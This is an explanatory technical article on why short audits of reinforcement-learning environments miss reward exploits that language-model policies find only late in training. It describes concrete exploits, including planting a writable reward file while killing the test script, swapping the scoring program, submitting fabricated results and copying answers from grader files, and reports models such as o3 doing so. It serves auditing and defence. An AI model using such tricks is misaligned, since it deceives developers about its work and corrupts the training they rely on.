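# Reward exploits that a policy reaches only after long reinforcement-learning training

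## Environments, graders and audits before training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Companies that build large language models use it after training the model to predict text.

The scoring often has flaws. In some tasks a model can get the full score without doing the work, and training then reinforces whatever behaviour got it. Engineers look for such flaws before training starts and fix the ones they find. They tend to miss flaws that exist from the start of training but that the model exploits only much later, because early on it almost never does what would trigger them.

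### From prompt to update

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell training tasks, and they describe how this training works in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. The model receives a task and a set of actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader, which may be a set of software tests or a language model with a marking scheme, scores the attempt. Training then uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some people use "environment" to mean a single container with one task in it, while others mean a whole collection. The narrower sense suits the study of flaws, so here an environment is a task together with the tools, files and sandbox (an isolated computer) in which the model acts.

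In a coding task, for example, the prompt might describe a bug in a software project. The model reads files, edits them, runs commands and then stops. The grader runs the project's tests and returns a reward, usually 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. One such attempt, from prompt to reward, is called a rollout. The model in training is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over actions. Rollouts of the same policy on the same prompt usually differ, and a given behaviour may appear in half of all rollouts or in one in a million.

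Training works on many rollouts at a time. Xiaomi's developers give the numbers for a large run in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each step takes 1,568 prompts and makes 16 rollouts of each, about 25,000 in all, at roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (pieces of words) per rollout. The algorithm compares the attempts at each prompt with one another. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout lies 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it. These differences are the advantages, and in simplified form the change in the weights θ is

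Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

where q is the prompt, oᵢ is rollout number i, Aᵢ is its advantage and π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the policy produces that rollout. A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more probable and a negative one makes them less so. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing, so Xiaomi's developers filter such groups out.

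Each update changes the policy slightly, and later rollouts come from the new version. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. A behaviour that never occurs at one checkpoint may be common at another.

The formula does not depend on how a rollout earned its reward. A rollout that earns reward by doing the intended task is an honest solution. An exploit is a way of getting reward from a flaw in the grader or environment without doing the task, and using one is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a language model that had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. The script that checks submissions never loads the trained model. After reading the script, the language model submitted an empty model file with invented figures, which the script accepted. Had that score been a training reward, the update would have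 reinforced the fabrication just as it reinforces good work.

### A results file that the agent can write to

In a coding task, for example, a script runs the tests and then writes the score to a results file. The grader reads the reward from that file. The flaw is that the agent (the model acting through its tools) can also write to the directory containing the file.

An agent can therefore write a 1 to that file. The script would normally overwrite it with the true score, so the agent must also keep the script from reaching its last line, for instance by submitting code that kills the test process as soon as the tests load it. The grader then reads the 1, even though the bug is still in the project.

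In Harbor, a framework for packaging agent tasks, the test script writes a numerical reward to a file inside the environment, and Harbor reads that file to decide whether the attempt succeeded. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot tamper with the file or the programs that write it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automatic auditor for benchmarks, describes an exploit of a Harbor task in which the agent did both. The agent wrote a reward value in advance, which Harbor read if the scoring script stopped early. It also replaced the real Python program with one that wrote the same value again if the script carried on. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments, lists among the flaws found a test runner that read back a reward file the agent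 could plant.

A reward file that the agent can write to is easy to fix once somebody has noticed it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the agent's code runs under a user account that cannot write the reward file, and the verifier terminates the agent's processes before it computes the reward. In *sudo L7* (2026), another such benchmark, the grade comes from the grader's own output, and the verifier flags any reward file that already exists. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gives a model write access to its evaluator as a testbed, and cautions that production systems are not typically set up that way. The writable reward file is best treated as an example of a larger class of flaws, many of which are much harder to spot.

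### What a short audit consists of

A short audit uses a few rollouts, usually from a fixed model, to check an environment before training. Published audits differ in detail but share most of their parts, and the results-file task shows how each part can fail to find a problem.

Auditors confirm that the grader scores known cases correctly. When a task comes with a reference solution, Xiaomi's developers require that the tests for the bug fail before the solution is applied and pass afterwards, with the same outcome over eight reruns. The results-file task passes this check because its script runs to the end in both cases, writing a 0 for the original project and a 1 with the reference solution.

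They also hand in submissions that do no work. Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that gives empty responses on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. The instructions for writing reward scripts in *CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of tasks in which a model operates desktop software, also require a reward of zero, or very close to it, for the untouched starting state. Such checks catch real faults. In one environment of Zarov and colleagues, which asked for a WebAssembly interpreter, a submission that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. But these checks miss the results-file exploit, which earns a reward only when a submission both plants the file and stops the script. An empty submission lets the script finish and scores 0, and one that merely crashes the tests leaves no file behind and also scores 0.

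Another kind of audit uses ordinary attempts by a capable model. In the Xiaomi pipeline, an agent tries each coding task four times. An auditing agent then reads the patches, test output and full logs, judges each solution against the specification, and compares its judgement with the reward. A passing solution that it judges wrong points to a gap in the tests. This audit can expose an exploit only if one of the four rollouts contains it, and a model working on the bug has little reason to access the results directory.

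Some auditors therefore tell an agent to cheat. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. The model saw the bug description, the relevant tests and the opening lines of the true fix, and proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the true fix when run. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the same prompt and tests, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled the measured rate, to an average of 57.8% over three runs. Single runs found 28 or 29 hackable tasks and the three together found 35, so each run missed some. The tasks come from only two software projects, so the rates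 may not hold elsewhere.

Xiaomi's developers took the same idea further. Their "hack agent" searched the prepared environments, the developers fixed the exploits it found, and they ran it again until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. They still warn that as the policy changes, it may find shortcuts that this screening missed.

Code review does not depend on a model happening to misbehave. Wang and colleagues advise reviewers to ask, for every input the scorer reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it. A reviewer who asks this about the results file can answer it within a minute. Other flaws are harder to spot. Zarov and colleagues also had a proof checker that compared only the types of definitions, so an agent could rewrite their contents. Although they had audited the environments before launch, they first found many of their classes of flaw in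 rollouts during training, not by reading code. A founder of a company that sells environments told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

### When an exploit counts as late

The exploit probability p is the chance that one rollout of a given policy uses a given exploit, and p₀ is its value at the start of training. An exploit is late if the flaw exists when training starts, p₀ is so small that the early policy almost never triggers it, and p later grows until the policy triggers it often enough to learn from the reward. In the running example, the directory is writable from the first day, but the starting policy edits source code and leaves the directory alone. A much later checkpoint routinely plants the file.

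The requirement that the flaw exist at the start excludes flaws that engineers introduce during a run. If somebody replaces a container image halfway through and leaves the answers inside, the exploit appears late only because the flaw did not exist earlier, and no audit of the original environment could have found it.

Fixing one flaw can affect when a policy starts to exploit another. Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from the software repositories in their coding tasks because agents had been reading the true fix there. In one audit after that change, 24 of 66 sessions in one environment fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub over the network, and they scored 0.58 on average against 0.05 for the rest. The network route was presumably open all along and became worth using once the easier one was closed. The timing of the exploit depended as much on the repair as on the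 length of training, so such cases are weak evidence about how long an exploit takes to emerge by itself.

Requiring p₀ to be small excludes exploits that models try immediately. Thaman ran 13 existing models on tasks with natural shortcuts and found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%, using only 40 task instances per model in the main setting. In one rollout, OpenAI's o3 listed the task directory, noticed an index file meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it in two tool calls, instead of the roughly eight that the honest route takes. A few dozen rollouts are enough to find exploits like this.

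In Thaman's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no exploits on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate on the same tasks. How late an exploit appears therefore depends on both the environment and the starting policy. One model may exploit a flaw in its first batch, while another may do so only after long training, and an audit with the second model would miss the flaw.

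Reward flaws are much older than language-model training. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as a reward for intermediate steps that changed which behaviour was optimal. The scoring was flawed from the start, but OpenAI does not say when in training the circling began, so it is unclear whether the agent found the exploit late.

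Three factors can delay an exploit until late in training. First, the exploit may be rarely sampled. When p₀ is tiny, the few rollouts of an audit will most likely contain no instance of it, and neither will many early training batches. Second, learning can amplify the exploit, since a single rewarded instance can raise p, and a higher p puts more instances into later batches. Third, some exploits need a state of the environment that only a trained policy reaches. An agent that gives up after ten commands may never run the test script, and so never see where the results file goes. An agent that works for hours will have run the script many times and learned from its output where the file goes.

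## The chance that a short audit samples a rare exploit

Hold the policy fixed, and suppose that each rollout uses a given exploit with probability p, whatever happens in the other rollouts. One rollout avoids the exploit with probability 1 − p, and n rollouts all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When an exploit appears in only a small fraction p of rollouts, the chance that an audit of n rollouts catches it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of exploits in the sample. The chance is about 10% when np is 0.1, 63% when np is 1, and 95% when np is 3. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching the exploit therefore needs about 3/p rollouts. This is 30,000 rollouts if the policy uses the exploit once in 10,000 rollouts, and 3 million if it uses it once in a million.

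Researchers who study rare outputs of language models also need very many samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a fixed model with a fixed prompt produces a rare output. They expect an output with probability p to appear once in every 1/p ordinary rollouts, and some of the outputs they study have probabilities near one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, call plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Both groups worked with small models, and long agent rollouts take far more compute. At the rollout lengths in *MiMo-V2.6*, 3 million rollouts would take between 330 and 450 billion tokens.

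### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit of n rollouts that finds no exploit still puts an upper limit on p, the probability that a rollout contains the exploit. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. If p were higher than that, the audit would have less than a 5% chance of missing the exploit.

Medical statisticians have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit the formula to Hanley and restrict it to samples larger than 30. Under this rule, a surgeon with no complications in 300 operations can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 1%.

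Below 30 rollouts, the approximation is too inaccurate and an auditor needs the exact equation. For four rollouts it gives an upper limit of 53%, so four clean attempts at a task cannot exclude an exploit that the policy would use about half the time. The true p may be far below this limit, or zero, and an auditor cannot tell which from a clean audit alone.

### An audit against one training step

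Xiaomi's audit samples four attempts at each coding task, while a single training step samples 25,088 rollouts. The table gives the chance of at least one exploit in 4 or 25,088 rollouts, in an audit of 1,000 rollouts, and in a hypothetical run of 200 steps, assuming the policy stays fixed.

| Rollouts | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
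| 25,088 (one training step) | 92% | 2.5% |
| about 5 million (200 steps) | over 99.9% | 99% |

If an exploit appears in one in 10,000 rollouts, an audit of 1,000 rollouts will probably miss it, but the first training step will probably contain it. If it appears in one in a million, it is very unlikely to appear in the audit or in any particular training step, but it is nearly certain to appear at some point in the run.

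Even if a correctly run audit finds no exploits in 1,000 rollouts, p could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the first training step of 25,088 rollouts would contain about 75 rewarded exploits.

An exploit with a constant p of one in a million first appears, on average, after a million rollouts, which is about 40 steps of this size. Somebody reading the logs might conclude that the policy learned the exploit around step 40, although p had not changed. One sighting is therefore poor evidence that p has changed, and a rising rate of sightings over many steps is much better evidence.

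### Flaws in every task and flaws in one

The table holds only if every task has the flaw, so that every rollout is a chance to exploit it. A results file that the agent can write to may well be such a flaw, since thousands of tasks can use the same test script. Many flaws exist in fewer tasks. Cybersecurity tasks make up 4% of the training mix in *MiMo-V2.6*. If each batch has the same mix, a flaw found only in those tasks gets about 1,000 rollouts per step. An exploit with p of one in 10,000 then has about a 10% chance of appearing in a given step, but would still almost certainly appear within 200 steps.

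An exploit is much harder to sample when only one task has the flaw. Suppose each step draws 1,568 tasks uniformly from a training set of 10,000. The flawed task then comes up about once every six steps, so a 200-step run draws it about 31 times and makes about 500 rollouts of it. If p, the chance that a rollout of a flawed task exploits it, is one in 10,000, the run has about a 5% chance of sampling at least one exploit. When every task has the flaw, a single step has a 92% chance. With only one flawed task, a 95% chance would take nearly 12,000 steps.

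Four attempts at one task are a very weak test for a flaw in that task alone, but four attempts at each of 10,000 tasks are a reasonable test for a moderately rare exploit of a flaw that all the tasks share. If the policy exploits the shared flaw with a probability p of one in 10,000 per rollout, about four of the audit's 40,000 rollouts will exploit it, and the chance of at least one is 98%. If p is one in a million, that chance falls to 4%. In either case, the auditor must be able to recognise an exploit from one odd rollout.

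A large training set can contain many separate flaws, which again makes training more likely than the audit to trigger an exploit. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks each had its own flaw with p of one in 10,000, an audit with four attempts at every task would trigger 0.4 exploits on average. The 200-step run would trigger about 50, although any given flaw would probably go unused.

In reality p differs from task to task, and the formula has to allow for that. If rollout i has its own probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one exploit is

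1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this expression for the risk that a model gives a harmful answer to at least one of many queries. To measure the individual probabilities, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They sampled 100 answers per request, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten requests had produced a harmful answer. Many requests had a small but nonzero chance of producing one. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single request works often, and that much of it usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. An auditor who happens not to sample the highest-probability tasks can therefore miss much of the risk.

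### Why a thousand rollouts can be worth far fewer

If the policy, prompt and settings are fixed and the sampler draws fresh random numbers each time, the rollouts are independent. But they all come from one narrow distribution, and auditors usually want to know about everything that training will contain. Rollouts of the same task share that task's exploit probability p, so sampling more of them reveals little about other tasks.

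Suppose that one task in 100 has a flaw, and that the policy exploits it in 1% of rollouts on that task, so the average rate over all tasks is one in 10,000. If an auditor runs one rollout on each of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the chance of seeing the exploit is about 10%. With 100 rollouts on each of ten tasks it is 6%, and with all 1,000 on a single task it is 1%. Repeating tasks lowers the chance much less in training, where rollouts are spread over many tasks. With 16 rollouts on each of 1,568 tasks, the chance that the exploit appears is still about 90%.

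The choice of prompts can also change the measured rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models give severe responses under different reference distributions of prompts. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the estimate was 0.39% with one distribution and 1.63% with another. The same change made little difference for Qwen3-14B, with estimates of 0.33% and 0.39%, so an auditor can't apply one correction factor to every model.

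Lowering the sampling temperature makes an audit less likely to find a rare exploit, because the sampler favours the likeliest next token more strongly. Suppose the policy gives a 99% chance to opening the source code and a 1% chance to opening the results directory. At temperature 1, the sampler uses these probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, it squares them and rescales, so the 1% becomes 0.01%. If an exploit needs two such choices, its probability falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 100 million. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the likeliest token, so repeated rollouts are nearly identical and a thousand of them provide little more information than one.

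Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.97 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 97% probability. In the example, the first option already has 99%, so the sampler would never open the results directory from that point. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, a threshold of 0.97 leaves fewer than five candidate tokens on average. An exploit may therefore have a positive probability under the model's distribution but zero probability under the sampler. An audit with a tighter cut-off than training will miss exploits that training can reach.

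Token limits can also keep an audit from sampling an exploit. Rollouts in Xiaomi's run average 110,000 tokens or more. An audit that stops each attempt at 30,000 tokens misses anything the policy does after that point, however many attempts the auditor makes. The harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools, can also affect rollout length. In Xiaomi's run, one harness produced rollouts less than half as long as the others did on the same coding tasks.

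The order in which rollouts finish can bias a sample. Xiaomi's developers noticed that among slow tasks the shorter rollouts finish first, so the first batch after a restart contains too many of them. An auditor who stops after the first 1,000 finished attempts would also oversample short attempts and miss the long ones in which some exploits occur.

### A rare form of reward hacking, measured at scale

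There are few published rates for rare exploits in training environments, but OpenAI researchers have measured a rare form of reward hacking in a deployed product. The model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which they call calculator hacking. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues wanted to predict how often a model would misbehave before releasing it. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded that reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the two rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

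Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or about one in 2,800. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 30% chance of containing a case at the real rate, but under 2% at the predicted rate. They attribute most of the 21-fold error to differences between their sampling set-up and the production system, and less to changes in what users were asking. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production system, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. An auditor whose sandbox differs from the training sandbox should expect similar errors, and could not detect them without a later measurement.

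The method also cannot reliably detect failures below a certain rate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations. Their stated limit matches the 3/n rule, with a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if its true rate is about 0.003%. For the original method, OpenAI gives a limit of about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

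Rates from chat data are unlikely to carry over to coding environments. For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents and tools, Sheahan and Carroll's predictions had errors about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. The conversations they used were mostly short and involved little tool use. Estimating p for an agent that edits files for hours requires rollouts from that kind of agent.

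### Exploits that the starting policy never samples

If a policy uses an exploit with a fixed probability p per episode, the expected number of uses in n episodes is np. A short audit can therefore miss an exploit that a long run finds, as long as np becomes large enough over the run. A fixed p cannot explain the discovery of exploits that start out so rare that np stays far below 1 for the whole run.

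The results-file exploit takes four steps: finding the directory, realising what the file is for, planting the 1 and stopping the test script. If the starting policy takes each of these steps, given the ones before, with a probability of one in 100, p₀ is one in 100 million. The chance of at least one exploit over 200 training steps of 25,088 rollouts is then about 5%. If the probability of each exploit step is one in 1,000, p₀ is one in a trillion and the chance over the whole run is about one in 200,000. Under top-p sampling, the chance may be exactly zero.

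If a policy with such a small p₀ plants the file in a large share of its rollouts late in training, luck is not a plausible explanation. Something must have raised p during the run, probably by making the separate steps more likely before any rollout combined them.

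## How training makes a rare exploit common

Training can raise p, the probability of the exploit, by rewarding rollouts that use it. Updates from ordinary rollouts also raise or lower p before the policy has ever used the exploit. The effect of rewarding the exploit is easier to calculate.

### Growth in the simplest model

Suppose that in each rollout the policy either uses the exploit, with probability p, or does something else, and that the exploit earns Δ more reward on average than the alternative. The policy has one parameter, a score θ, which sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses the same form to study why reinforcement learning stalls.

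The average reward is a constant plus pΔ. Plain policy gradient raises θ in proportion to how steeply the average reward climbs with θ. That slope is Δp(1 − p), so with a learning rate η

dθ/dt = ηΔp(1 − p)

A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)²

While p, the probability of using the exploit, is small, it grows roughly in proportion to p². One factor of p comes from sampling, because a policy that uses the exploit in one rollout in 1,000 can learn from it only in that rollout. The other comes from converting the exploit's score, θ, into a probability. Raising θ by 0.1 takes p from 50% to 52.5%, but only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Schaul and colleagues show that supervised learning has neither the sampling factor, because the model sees the right answer whatever it would have done, nor the long plateaus.

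The time for p to grow from p₀ to one half is

t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (ηΔ)

For small p₀ this is roughly 1/(ηΔp₀).

Natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's behaviour. In this model it cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the equation for θ, which leaves dθ/dt = ηΔ and

dp/dt = ηΔp(1 − p)

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) links this method to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe a fitter type spreading through a population. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the step-by-step version: each update multiplies an action's probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the action's expected reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With two options, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(ηΔ) per unit of time, and p reaches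 one half after

t = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηΔ)

With ηΔ = 1, an exploit that starts at p₀ = 0.001 reaches a probability of one half after about 1,013 units of time under plain policy gradient and 6.9 under natural policy gradient. If it starts at 0.0001, the times are about 10,017 and 9.2. An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long under the plain method, but only 2.3 units longer under the natural one. The table splits these times into stages.

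| Rise in p | Plain policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 9,005 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.4 |
| 10% to 50% | 13 | 2.2 |

Under plain policy gradient, an exploit whose rate starts at 0.1% stays below 10% for almost 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%, then rises from 10% to 50% in about 13 time units. On a linear scale, the rate looks close to zero for nearly the whole run and then rises sharply, although the same equation governs it throughout. Under natural policy gradient, the rate also looks flat at first, because it stays below 10% for about two thirds of the time it takes to reach 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the natural policy gradient curve is almost straight from the start, so an engineer who could measure such small rates would see the rise coming.

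Both equations assume that every batch contains exactly the average share of exploits. When p is tiny, most real batches contain none, so growth also has to wait until the policy first samples the exploit. At Xiaomi's batch size, this takes about 40 steps when p is one in a million.

One reward may not be enough to make the exploit common. Suppose that each rewarded use multiplies p by 1.1. Each wait for the next use is then slightly shorter than the last, and the waits add up to 11 times the first, or about 440 steps. If each reward doubled p, the total would be only 80 steps. In the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), an exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its rate rose sharply.

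### What the other attempts at the task earned

How hard one reward pushes depends on the other attempts at the same task. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). Besides subtracting the group's average reward, it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

If one rollout of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The rewarded rollout then has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If nine of the 16 earn the reward, each of the nine has an advantage of only about 0.88. (Some implementations use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 3.75 and 0.85.)

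When the policy exploits a task that it otherwise never solves, the exploit is likely to be the only rewarded rollout in its group and so to get the full 3.9. On a task that the policy solves honestly about half the time, the same exploit gets less than a quarter of that, and the update reinforces each honest solution in the group just as strongly.

In a group of G rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 7.9 when G is 64. A larger group is also more likely to contain a rare exploit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems with between 16 and 64 rollouts per problem, and found that more rollouts can make widespread reward hacking start earlier.

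Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a second language model's judgment as the only reward. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket. The untrained policy gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to give them more often. They then trained on hard problems and on easy ones, with the same judges and starting policies. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

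Training makes an exploit more common only if the exploit earns more reward than the policy's average attempt. Suppose that planting the results file works in half of the rollouts that try it. Training then discourages it on tasks that the policy solves 60% of the time and encourages it on tasks that the policy never solves. In one run, Lyu and colleagues expected answers posing as a system message to become the main exploit. The judge accepted such answers on 30% of problems, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, and the exploit's rate stayed flat.

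The sampler in *MiMo-V2.6* removes groups whose attempts all pass or all fail, which changes these weights again. Suppose that a step draws 1,568 tasks, of which the policy never solves half, always solves a quarter and sometimes solves the rest, and that p is one in 10,000. About one of the 784 groups on unsolved tasks will contain an exploit. The filter keeps that group and removes the other groups on unsolved tasks, along with those on tasks the policy always solves. About 393 groups remain, so the exploited group counts for about four times as much if the update averages over them. If the sampler instead keeps drawing tasks until it has 1,568 mixed groups, it draws about four times as many tasks, and about five exploited groups reach each update.

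The filter can also hide an exploit that the policy always uses. When the policy exploits a task in all 16 rollouts, the sampler drops the group, so nothing on that task trains the policy away from the exploit. Engineers who read only the groups that reach the update will miss these tasks.

### Why honest learning can delay an exploit

Suppose the exploit always earns the reward and other attempts at the same task earn it a fraction s of the time. The reward difference Δ is then 1 − s. On a task the policy solves 95% of the time, Δ is 0.05, and under plain policy gradient the exploit takes 20 times as long to spread as on a task the policy never solves.

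A policy can also settle on honest work first and move to the exploit much later. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three options, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Plain policy gradient changes each option's score in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, so the average reward is about 0.15. It samples the 0.9 option five times as often as the best one, and the update to the 0.9 option's score is more than four times as large, so the policy moves to that option first. The average reward is then close to 0.9, and the best option's advantage over the average has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.1. The policy needs more than 7,000 iterations to leave the 0.9 option. If the 1.0 and 0.9 options swap starting probabilities,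 it finds the best one quickly.

The 0.1 option can represent failed attempts, the 0.9 option honest solutions that nearly always pass, and the 1.0 option the exploit. Although the exploit was available and had the highest reward from the first step, the policy would still appear for thousands of steps to have learned to do the work.

Honest and exploited reward also compete in language models. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, gave two small models write access to the function that tested their code, and limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update. The tighter the limit, the sooner successful exploits took over. When they used easier problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never switched to exploiting. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still switched. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps and mostly failed,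 so the attempt was not rare, and the experiment bears only on the competition for reward.

The order of tasks can have the same effect. Deng and colleagues found that a run starting with easy problems reached widespread hacking sooner than runs with many other orderings. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in the run, when correct rollouts are rare and compete only weakly with an exploit the policy has already discovered.

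On tasks that the policy never solves, Δ is large from the first day, and competition on the same task cannot explain a delay. Competition between tasks might. Schaul and colleagues trained a tiny model on two tasks that share one parameter, which each task pushes in the opposite direction. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, then

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The second term is the interference from the other task. When J₁ is 1% and J₂ is 30%, the interference is about ten times as large as the first term, so J₁ falls. J₁ starts to rise only when the model has almost finished learning the second task, with J₂ at about 98%, or later if J₁ has dropped further by then. If using the exploit is the first task and honest coding is the second, the exploit's rate rises only after progress on honest coding has levelled off. The equation describes only tasks that conflict, but real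 tasks also help each other through shared parameters.

### How p can rise before the policy has used the exploit

In the simplest model, the exploit has to earn rewards before its score can rise. A neural network, however, uses the same weights for all behaviours instead of keeping a separate score for each, so an update from one kind of rollout changes the probability of others.

In the results-file example, each of the exploit's four steps starts at one in 100, so p₀ is one in 100 million. Suppose ordinary debugging tasks teach the policy to find the directory and work out what the file is for, so that each of those two steps now happens half the time. If planting the 1 and stopping the script stay at one in 100, the exploit probability rises 2,500-fold to one in 40,000 before any rollout has exploited anything. At Xiaomi's batch size, the first exploit would then appear within about two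 training steps.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed a behaviour spreading to tasks that were absent from reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned a small model to answer questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because Alice refuses them. The experiment shows that rewarding one behaviour can also make an unrewarded one more common. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately linked the two behaviours.

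The skills behind an exploit can also develop before the exploit is common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems with a flawed test harness. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that compares equal to anything. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong one could get through. The model improved first at judging correctness, then at predicting the tests' verdict, and then at explaining exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Checkpoints that hacked little but scored high on these questions were followed by checkpoints that hacked a lot. Some hacking had already occurred by then, so a few early rewarded exploits may have taught part of the skill.

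Rewarding an exploit on one task can also make exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted a model of training to their coding runs and used it to estimate, for each problem, how much rewarding an exploit on that problem increased exploits on the others. The three problems with the largest estimated effect had rollouts that hard-coded answers or took similar shortcuts. In one of their two environments, plainly hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the visible tests, but eventually became dominant.

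### When training makes an exploit rarer

A policy's probabilities add up to one, so making some rollouts more likely makes others less likely. Most rewards in a healthy run go to honest solutions. If a rare exploit has not yet been rewarded, reinforcing those solutions can make it too unlikely for the policy to sample. Lyu and colleagues cite Yue and others (2025) for the finding that this kind of training mostly reweights outputs that the starting model already produces.

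A rare exploit also becomes rarer relative to a common honest solution if both earn the same reward and some attempts still fail. Barzdukas and colleagues analysed a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours and learns only how often to use each one. If two behaviours both earn the highest reward and others earn less, plain policy gradient keeps increasing the ratio of the initially more common one to the other. The effect fades as the failures disappear.

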